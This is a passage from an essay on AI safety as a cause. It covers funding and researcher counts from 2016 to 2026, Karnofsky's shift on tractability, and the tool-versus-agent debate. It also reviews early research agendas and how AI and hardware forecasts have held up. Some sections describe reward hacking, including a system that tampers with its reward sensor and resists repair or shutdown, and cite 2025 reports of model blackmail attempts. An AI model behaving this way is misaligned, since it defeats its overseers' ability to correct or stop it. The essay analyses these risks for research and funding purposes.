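| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | Universities set up new centres |

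The company figures are very rough. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed that each researcher cost their employer $300,000 a year. He left out mainstream computer science that might help, such as methods for proving that a program does what its designers intended. So the totals cover people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. More than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme by 2016, but their average spending was only about $130,000.

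These figures fit the April 2016 estimate of "well under $10 million a year". The 2017 forecast matches the $10 million that Wiblin used to score the problem. At 2014's level of spending, AI would have scored about 9.5 points for neglectedness instead of 8.

### Tens of millions raised, and few people to spend it

The conflict with "several tens of millions" comes mostly from the difference between raising money and spending it. Farquhar counted money in the year the work happened. Universities take months to process a grant, so he assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Even if all of Musk's $10 million had been spent on that schedule, it would have added nothing to the total for 2015 and only $3.7 million to the total for 2016.

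If donors had promised $30 million by January 2016, about $8 million would be left after subtracting the roughly $5 million the field had spent in the previous two years and the roughly $17 million it would spend in the next two according to Farquhar's figures. 80,000 Hours did not itemise its total, so some of the money may also have been for projects only partly about safety.

This backlog helps explain why 80,000 Hours thought the field was shorter of talent than of funding. Few people working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research. A donor could give money in a day, but training someone to lead a research project took years. Karnofsky had the same difficulty at Open Philanthropy, where he saw few grants that were ready to make and his senior staff's time was scarcer than money.

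Companies also hired from the same small group of researchers. By early 2017 several key researchers had left MIRI, Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar pointed out that someone who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI might add about ten times as much to his spending figures while doing similar work. The doubling of spending in 2016 therefore probably overstates the growth in research.

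Technical AI safety teams were tiny at the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, probably had 0.5–1.5.

Money was still short in places, though. Karnofsky thought some of the existing organisations could use substantially more, and applicants to the Future of Life Institute had asked for about ten times what Musk gave. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, so it had a reason to favour the view that the field mainly needed people. Its claim is most convincing for researchers able to lead a safety project, and less so for academics who already had a project and needed funding.

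### What counts as a small amount?

According to provisional data reported by AI Impacts, investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, a figure that had been growing by around 50% a year. That is about 760 times the safety spending Farquhar counted, and it leaves out what companies like Google and Baidu spent on their own laboratories.

80,000 Hours made this comparison more cautiously, saying that people spent over 100 times as much on developing AI. Sadoff objected, fairly, that spending in a parallel field is a poor measure of neglect. Carmakers spend far more on building cars than on testing brakes, but that ratio alone doesn't show that they neglect brakes. Neglectedness depends on how much useful work remains undone. Spending on development still matters, because if it brings dangerous AI closer, safety researchers have less time to do their work.

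Comparing AI with other causes avoids Sadoff's objection. In 2016, the world spent about 46,000 times as much on health in poor countries as on AI safety. Even the campaign to end factory farming, which 80,000 Hours also considered neglected, probably had more money than AI safety.

### Why so few researchers worked on it

80,000 Hours thought neglect was a good sign only if people had bad reasons for neglecting the problem, so it matters why AI researchers stayed away.

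Karnofsky thought long-term AI risks were neglected because the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to work on them. Researchers build careers by publishing results that their colleagues value, and few of their colleagues valued this subject.

The field's early over-optimism probably made the neglect worse, because anyone who talked seriously about machines more intelligent than people risked sounding like the enthusiasts of the 1950s and 1960s. A panel set up by the main American AI society in 2008–09 was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, but its members agreed that more research on keeping complex systems predictable would be valuable. Karnofsky also worried that researchers who feared regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

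Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, thought the work was premature. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He said people might have to deal with that in hundreds of years, once they had settled the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He made the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

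Ng had a technical reason for expecting human-level AI to take a long time. Translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about machines taking people's jobs.

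If human-level AI was centuries away, researchers had a good reason to neglect its dangers. But the translation example shows only that the algorithms of 2015 were inefficient. It is little evidence of how long it would take to find better ones, or of whether much more data and computing power could make up for the inefficiency. Ng was also talking about software turning "evil", which was not what worried Bostrom. Not everyone at Baidu agreed with Ng. Amodei, for example, worked there while advising Open Philanthropy.

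### What 25 researchers said in private

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how many other researchers shared Ng's view. In the months before its May 2016 announcement, it asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find critics. It spoke to 25. About three quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were students or junior researchers.

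Karnofsky had expected more strong sceptics. A couple of the 25 were highly sceptical, but most seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's plans. He stressed that they would not necessarily endorse everything in those plans. Most of the 25 had not spent much time thinking about the risks. The conversations made him slightly more confident in the cause.

"Slightly" seems right. A few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. If all ten missing people were strong sceptics, there would be about 12 strong sceptics out of 35, or a third. Researchers also had a reason to be polite to an organisation that was about to start making grants in their field.

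The conversations are better evidence of why the problem was neglected than of how serious it was, because few of these researchers had studied the argument and rejected it. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly in 2015 about the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. If the signatories really supported research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking much about it, the people best placed to examine the problem were failing to do so, which supports the claim of neglect but gives no reason to think the danger is real.

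### Would AI companies have done the work anyway?

Low spending on AI risk in 2016 would matter much less if AI companies were about to do the work themselves. OpenAI's founders had just announced the new laboratory, with $1 billion pledged and a promise to benefit humanity. Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their products do what customers want.

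Karnofsky accepted that several well-funded laboratories had shown interest, but he thought there was still little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions. He also wanted policy experts to study how governments and companies should respond to different kinds of advanced AI. AI companies have less reason to fund this research, particularly if its conclusions might restrict them.

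In one respect, OpenAI's arrival made the problem more neglected, because Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants, was now concentrating his time, effort and significant funding on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on that scale, and government funders seemed heavily constrained.

He thought his argument that the cause was neglected was "fairly strong", but that the companies and other researchers might "end up pursuing essentially all relevant angles" and make Open Philanthropy's work unnecessary. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had raised a similar worry, that other people would do the most important work later, once the dangers were closer and easier to understand.

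At first the companies did very little safety research. A year after OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI and Google Brain together had the equivalent of perhaps one full-time safety researcher. Farquhar assumed that a researcher cost $300,000 a year, so even 1.5 would have cost only $450,000.

Companies did much more safety work later, which partly supports the objection that it would have happened anyway. But some of the people who did it entered the field through effective altruism. One example 80,000 Hours gives is Neel Nanda, a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers, who helped him find internships. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads a team that studies how AI models work internally. 80,000 Hours naturally chose a success story, and DeepMind might have hired someone else for the same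 job. Still, if the movement helped to staff company safety teams, their work cannot all be counted as work that would have happened without it.

### Is it still neglected?

80,000 Hours estimates that there were about 1,100 full-time AI safety researchers in 2025, roughly 600 of them technical, compared with fewer than 100 people in the field around 2016. Both figures probably miss people who do relevant work at organisations that don't call it AI safety.

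Donations have grown even faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, and the published figures for all the funders add up to about $570 million, nearly 90 times what the whole field spent in 2016.

The amounts expected for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, but this figure is less reliable. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. By November, the Foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

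The difference between giving and spending matters here too, because one grant from Coefficient, to the safety organisation Redwood Research, is for more than $70 million over two years. On the other hand, Manifund's list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which Farquhar included.

| | 2016 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $6.6 million spent | About $570 million donated in 2025 |
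| People working on AI safety | Fewer than 100 | About 1,100 |
| Investment in AI companies | $5 billion, in start-ups | About $47 billion in a year, in three companies |
| Money for ending factory farming | Under $100 million | About $400 million |

In absolute terms, AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Todd agrees, and he puts funding for ending factory farming at $400 million, which means that AI safety has overtaken a cause that probably had more money in 2016. If each doubling of funds still solves the same share of the problem, an extra dollar in 2016 achieved nearly 90 times as much as one in 2025.

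AI safety still gets much less funding than most large causes. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that about $1 billion a year is spent on controlling AI, compared with $10 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion on climate change. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and the first two are deliberately high. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post Open Philanthropy published before it changed its name, called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". The post was an appeal to other donors, but the comparison with pandemic spending supports its claim.

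The change relative to spending on AI itself is hard to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised the $47 billion in the table in the year to October 2025, about 80 times the donations to AI safety. The ratio in 2016 was 760, but the $47 billion covers only three companies. Todd puts total investment in more powerful AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and $300 billion would be more than 500 times the donations. So it is still reasonable to call AI safety neglected compared with AI development, but no longer on the size of its budget alone.

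The new money also depends on the industry that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. The news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, which could mean $37 billion a year in new giving to all causes. Much of that wealth would disappear if the companies' valuations collapsed. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that older donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, are also heavily exposed to AI.

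Some parts of the field are still as small as the whole field once was. 80,000 Hours now ranks the use of AI to concentrate power among its top three problems and estimates that only tens of people work on it directly.

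## Why was it thought solvable so early?

Solvability had the least evidence behind it. 80,000 Hours gave AI only 4 out of 8 points for solvability, and Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that tractability had long been his biggest reservation about the cause. He had first heard the argument for working on AI risk in 2007, nine years before he decided that donors could do something useful about it. Much of what changed his mind had little to do with whether the research would work.

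### Karnofsky's first reactions

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, and that year they met several people who later became effective altruists. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled finding these people's ideas about AI fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, and he was swayed most by how few experts endorsed them. He assumed that the right experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. MIRI's staff also thought they might build artificial general intelligence well before anyone else, which he found unrealistic.

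In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that it was a shame so many people laughed off the risks of AI, but that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed solvability directly in a phone call that May, which they published as an edited transcript. Karnofsky said that making safety tools for machines nobody knew how to build was like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn conceded that it might not be the ideal time, but he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is much worse than starting too early.

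He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was on the call, doubted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or it might be so unlike what people imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

Tallinn's comparison explains why someone would want to act, but not why acting would help, since a dying patient can still spend money on a cure that doesn't work.

### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

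MIRI wanted to work out how to give the first extremely powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, meaning one compatible with what people want. In a post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that this would probably fail, even if MIRI had a seemingly airtight argument that the goal was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted a comment pointing out that cryptographers still found mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

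He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares possible routes, gives each a score and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a program a *tool*. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He argued that a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and would have no reason to deceive anyone. It could even help people design a safe agent, which would make earlier research on the subject unnecessary.

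Karnofsky's remaining objection expanded on the Facebook comparison. Less general AI tools might change the world so much that any theory developed beforehand would be useless. Or safety might come naturally from making AI work, since programmers judged whether an assistant like Siri was intelligent by whether it was helpful. He saw an over 90% chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would increase the danger.

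He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, set itself few tests that it could fail, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, over a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, accepted many of the complaints about its past management.

Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would need much the same research as a safe agent. The tool would have to work out what its user wanted, predict the results of different plans, choose among far more plans than it could check one by one, and explain its choice. The explanation alone could be very hard. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could check the claim by reading the sequence, so the user would have to take it on trust. He also pointed out that a lot of software, such as stability control in cars and programs that trade shares, already acted without asking anyone.

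Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. This reply has held up best. Language models first became popular as tools that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. But companies then let them use computers and carry out tasks, because customers would pay for finished work as well as for advice.

MIRI answered the charge of irrelevance by saying that it was not committed to one AI design and was training experts who could judge which approaches were safe. Karnofsky replied that an organisation with such a broad mission should have to show more impressive achievements. His reply was fair, because although a broad mission is less likely to become irrelevant, it gives donors less to check.

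### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He began to suspect that most researchers had no strong counterargument to MIRI and just hadn't thought about the subject much. The reception of *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him most. He had skimmed the book before it came out, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools and agents.

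The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 confirmed his new view. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that it wasn't clear anyone had thought about the risks more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Technical progress also weakened the case for tool AI. In the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn had disagreed about whether programs would teach themselves to be intelligent. Karnofsky thought people would have to understand intelligence before they could write an intelligent program. His example was chess, where people had written the winning algorithms and no program had taught itself from the rules alone. By 2016 he had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such a system learns to act, so an agent might be easier to build than a tool. Its designers also can't easily see how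 it reaches its decisions, whereas they can with Google Maps. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself superhuman chess from the rules alone.

Most of this evidence was about the danger. Karnofsky had learned that experts had no strong hidden argument against taking AI risk seriously. This removed one reason to think the research was pointless, but it did not show that the research would succeed.

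### Would future AI be too different?

The objection Karnofsky had found most persuasive was that by the time anyone built transformative AI, researchers would be using such different methods that technical work done in 2016 would very probably be irrelevant. In its May 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons why he now found this less persuasive.

One was that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, a possibility to which he gave at least a 10% chance. Methods have less time to change in 20 years than in 100, so research was more likely to be relevant if AI came early. To see how much this matters, suppose that research done in 2016 has a 50% chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a 5% chance if it arrives later:

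| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Overall chance that the research is relevant | Share of that chance that comes from early AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 53% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 81% |

On these numbers, someone who raised the chance of early AI from 1% to 10% would also nearly double their estimate of how likely the research was to help. Estimates of how solvable the problem was therefore depended partly on the same forecast that made it seem urgent, and if that forecast was too high, both judgements were too favourable. Computing trends also affected the judgement of solvability, though slightly and indirectly, because Karnofsky had used them to check that AI within 20 years was possible.

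His other reason was that, after more conversations about technical problems, he thought a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive. The solutions might apply directly, lead to better ones, or show which properties a safe system should have. Even if the attempts failed, the problems would give researchers something definite to work on, which would help build a community. The strength of this reason depends on what the problems were.

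### Proofs, vacuum cleaners and values

MIRI's agenda was the most mathematical. One of its problems concerned an AI that can rewrite itself, but will switch to a new version only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the old one has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. But Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that a consistent mathematical system of reasonable strength can't prove that an equally strong system is reliable. The AI could switch to a version that used a weaker system, but each new version could then prove less than the one before.

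At a workshop in November 2012, the researcher Paul Christiano worked on getting around this by having a system assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of only proving or disproving them. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) notes that Christiano was still developing the idea almost a year later.

The problem is precise, and people could work on it without knowing when AI would arrive. But it matters mainly if advanced AI reasons by formal proof, which neural networks don't normally do. MIRI's agenda also included little about people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the agenda did not cover how to model human thinking, or how one AI should serve several people who want different things.

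The Future of Life Institute's priorities came out of the Puerto Rico conference and covered much more, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and privacy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four areas:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do something unwanted.
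- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. An engineer could prove that the robot met its specification, but the proof would not help because the specification should have required a clean floor.

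Russell and colleagues justified a modest investment by comparing it to fire insurance, as Wiblin did. The comparison doesn't show that the problem was solvable, because an insurer normally pays after a fire, whereas nobody knew whether this research would produce anything useful.

*Value learning* is meant to avoid the need for a written specification. The AI infers what people want from what they do or say, and asks or holds back when it is unsure. One difficulty is that people make mistakes. An AI that watches someone lose at chess every evening could conclude that the person likes losing, unless it knows that people often fail to get what they want.

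### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, a month after Open Philanthropy's announcement, six researchers published a list of safety problems that anyone working on machine learning could start on immediately. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used an imaginary office cleaning robot to illustrate five of them:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
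| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone because nobody has time to check each decision |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see if it helps |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Avoiding side effects sounds easy but quickly becomes difficult. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else in the building that it shouldn't damage. A penalty for any change would make the robot try to stop people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

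Another idea is to limit how much influence the robot has over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, and that researchers would make more progress on practical problems with existing methods. This was a big change from 2011, when Amodei doubted that ideas like "Friendly AI" would apply to real systems at all. Turning such ideas into questions about machine learning made them much easier to test. Open Philanthropy soon linked to the paper from its announcement, but Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were Open Philanthropy's main technical advisers, so this was not independent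 support.

### Changing the score instead of playing the game

Karnofsky chose a form of reward hacking to show non-technical readers an example of a problem worth studying. DeepMind's Atari player learns which buttons to press to get the highest score, which is its reward. It can affect only the game, so the best it can do is play well.

A more capable system that could act in the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum, then stop people from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. If perfect play scores 10,000 points and the altered sensor reports a billion, tampering is the better strategy by the system's only measure. Karnofsky pointed out that this would be a formally correct solution to the problem the designers had set.

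The system might also pass every test. It would need to know a great deal about the world to discover the strategy, so a weaker version, or the same version in a laboratory, might simply play the game. Researchers therefore wanted a system that pursued a real goal, which it could observe only indirectly, and did not treat the reward signal as the goal.

This example is strong evidence that there was something to study in 2016. The problem follows from how reinforcement learning works, and researchers could look for small versions of it in existing systems. But the problem could be clear without being solvable, and neither Karnofsky nor *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had a general solution.

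### Was it better to wait?

Even if research could help, it might help more if done later. Toby Ord examined this in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks. People see distant problems less clearly than near ones, which Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade on AI safety might find that they had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

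Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. People who train early can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work by other people later. Some research also has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before, though Ord was least certain about this.

In his essay, Ord therefore supported starting early, but mainly on recruitment, training and strategy. He made an exception for research that would show whether the risk was real, attract academics or keep supporters interested.

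Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a stronger reason for doing technical research immediately. If AI came early, few people would have had time to work on safety, so each of them would matter more. If it came late, a larger field could do the work. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using three ratios:

**value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)**

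The last ratio assumes, as in Cotton-Barratt's earlier work, that progress grows with the logarithm of effort. If the field would do 10,000 years of research before late AI but only 1,000 before early AI, an extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case. Researchers at Bostrom's institute supplied the estimates:

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI ÷ probability of later AI | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
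| Relevance of present work to early AI ÷ relevance to later AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Result | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

With the median estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely. But the ratio ranges from about an eighth to more than 150, so the model is mainly evidence that early AI was worth preparing for. When Cotton-Barratt instead assumed that work done now makes the whole field grow faster, the ratio fell to 0.66, which slightly favours preparing for later AI.

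Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting the possibility of AI arriving early because they hated looking silly. Someone who spent 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening would almost certainly seem, in hindsight, to have wasted the time.

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, explained that Open Philanthropy's main aim was to build a field, but that it also favoured work that would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. Supporting doctoral students served both purposes, since the students already had most of the technical skills. Dewey thought the problem looked more tractable than it had a year earlier because academics had been easier to interest than expected. That was good evidence that money could make the field grow, but much weaker evidence that the field would solve the problem. Dewey was still highly uncertain how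 hard that would be.

Waiting could also mean saving money to spend later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later used a mathematical model to argue that funders should probably be spending more immediately. It estimated that effective altruist funding had grown by 37% a year between 2015 and 2021. But saving was also risky, because some of that wealth depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

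### Could trying do harm?

Karnofsky thought publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate news stories. He worried that governments would respond with regulation that drove research underground or abroad, or that slowed down useful AI, which he thought posed few risks at the time. Paying people to study the misuse of AI could make this worse, because they would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible. He was interested in funding careful analysis of regulation even if it only made the case against regulating for the foreseeable future.

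Funders could also damage the field by backing research that leading scientists considered pointless, since those scientists might then take the whole subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's grant programme only because a panel of experts would choose the projects.

80,000 Hours had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would speed AI up, but it also expected the new laboratory to bring more money into safety research. It called the balance between these effects "pretty unclear". That May, Karnofsky listed his reservations without mentioning that people worried about AI might speed it up. The following year Open Philanthropy began a partnership with OpenAI, and Dewey had high hopes for it.

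In hindsight, the worry about speed was better founded. Governments did little to restrict AI research in the years after 2016, while OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its rivals to move faster. Effective altruists did not create OpenAI, and someone else might have built a similar product. But Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, recommended Bostrom's book the year before the company started, so warnings about AI may have helped create a company that brought powerful AI closer.

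### Which early research proved useful?

Value learning had the most practical success. In 2017 the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which a system tries different behaviours, a person judges them, and the system learns from those judgements. Dewey called this "a really promising research direction". OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it. The method was developed on simple simulated tasks and still worked on large language models, which is the best answer to the objection that future AI would be too different.

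It also made those models much easier to sell, so one of the field's main successes probably sped up AI development. A system that learns to win people's approval may also find ways to get it without doing what they want, a weakness of the method that the researchers of 2016 would have recognised.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has lasted better as a list of problems than as a source of solutions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its categories, alongside a newer survey that added monitoring and the wider effects of AI on society. Some of the problems have since appeared in experiments. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues reported blackmail attempts that resemble Karnofsky's fear that a system would protect its altered reward sensor. The same year, Schoen and colleagues reduced rule-breaking with extra training, but it remained unclear how models behave outside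 tests.

Karnofsky had also listed transparency among the promising problems in 2016. Companies now have whole teams working on it, including Nanda's at Google DeepMind.

MIRI's work on self-modifying AI and formal proof has had little influence on how companies train their models, and MIRI itself now concentrates on warning the public and policymakers. Karnofsky's 2012 prediction that the theory would prove irrelevant has so far been mostly right about that agenda.

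## How have the forecasts held up?

Many of the forecast dates have now passed. The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check, because manufacturers publish their chips' speeds and researchers can estimate what buyers pay.

### Can $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so that chips don't score higher just by using less precise numbers. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second.

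| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date forecast for a $1,000 machine | Share that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 | Date at the current rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | 88% | 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 0.9% | about 2038 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | 0.4% | about 2039 |

Moravec was right about the hardware. The comparison is rough because the speeds are theoretical peaks, the prices exclude the rest of the computer, and one of Moravec's instructions is not quite the same as one operation on an AI chip. But even a threefold error would move the date by less than three years.

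Bostrom's 1998 forecast for supercomputers was about right too. He expected the fastest one to reach roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, his high estimate of the brain's computing speed, between 2015 and 2024. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a Japanese machine of that speed in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Kurzweil's forecast was too early, only partly because he started from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. On his curve, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second by the end of 2025, more than a thousand times what it actually bought. Inflation explains less than a factor of two of that gap. Unlike Moore's law, his theory predicted accelerating growth, which has not appeared in chip prices. He expected the doubling time to shrink to about 11 months by 2023, but since then it has averaged about 20 months.

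The $1,000 budget was always too strict, as Grace argued. At late-2025 prices, the chips to match Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, cost about $114,000. Over four years of continuous use, that is a little over $3 an hour, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine. Grace had expected employers to be interested at $100 an hour. By that standard the hardware is already cheap, so hardware alone was not enough to produce human-level AI.

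### Is human-level AI here yet?

AI systems in late 2026 solve open problems in mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still can't do most jobs as well as a typical person.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models real tasks from its own work, according to its *Publications* page. None met its standard for an employee, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. This is only one employer, but its staff work at computers, and AI should be better suited to that work than to most other jobs.

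In October 2015, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. He was correct, as it had still not arrived after eleven years.

The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI. That year passed without it, an outcome their forecast had given a 90% chance. Someone who had accepted their dates and learned nothing else since would now lower the chance of human-level AI by 2050 from 50% to 44%. Few people would do that, because they have also seen how fast AI has improved. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years still has a decade left.

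People who use the same systems still disagree about how far away human-level AI is, partly because benchmarks are so different from jobs. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while an employee has to work out what the task is, remember what colleagues decided last month and notice mistakes that nobody has pointed out. Human-level AI could be close if AI systems can learn to do these things with a bit more training, but it could take much longer if new methods are needed.

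They also disagree about how long an AI must be able to work unaided. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander suggests that it may never need to manage a project lasting years. If many employees leave AI laboratories within a year, for example, a succession of short-term staff can do valuable work. He also mentions a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI would have to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. That February he wrote that current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mostly from people who expect existing methods to fail.

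### Three trends in place of one

Forecasters who wrote about the growth of computing power usually meant that computers were getting cheaper. AI has since benefited from cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms, three trends that are easy to confuse.

Forecasters who assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 to 24 months were about right, or slightly optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The growth rate from 2016 to 2025 was similar. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power. Over those nine years, doubling every 24 months would have given a 23-fold increase, and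 doubling every 18 months a 64-fold increase. An earlier Epoch AI study found slower growth in graphics chips, with computing power per dollar doubling every 2.07 years for those that AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top models.

Spending has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

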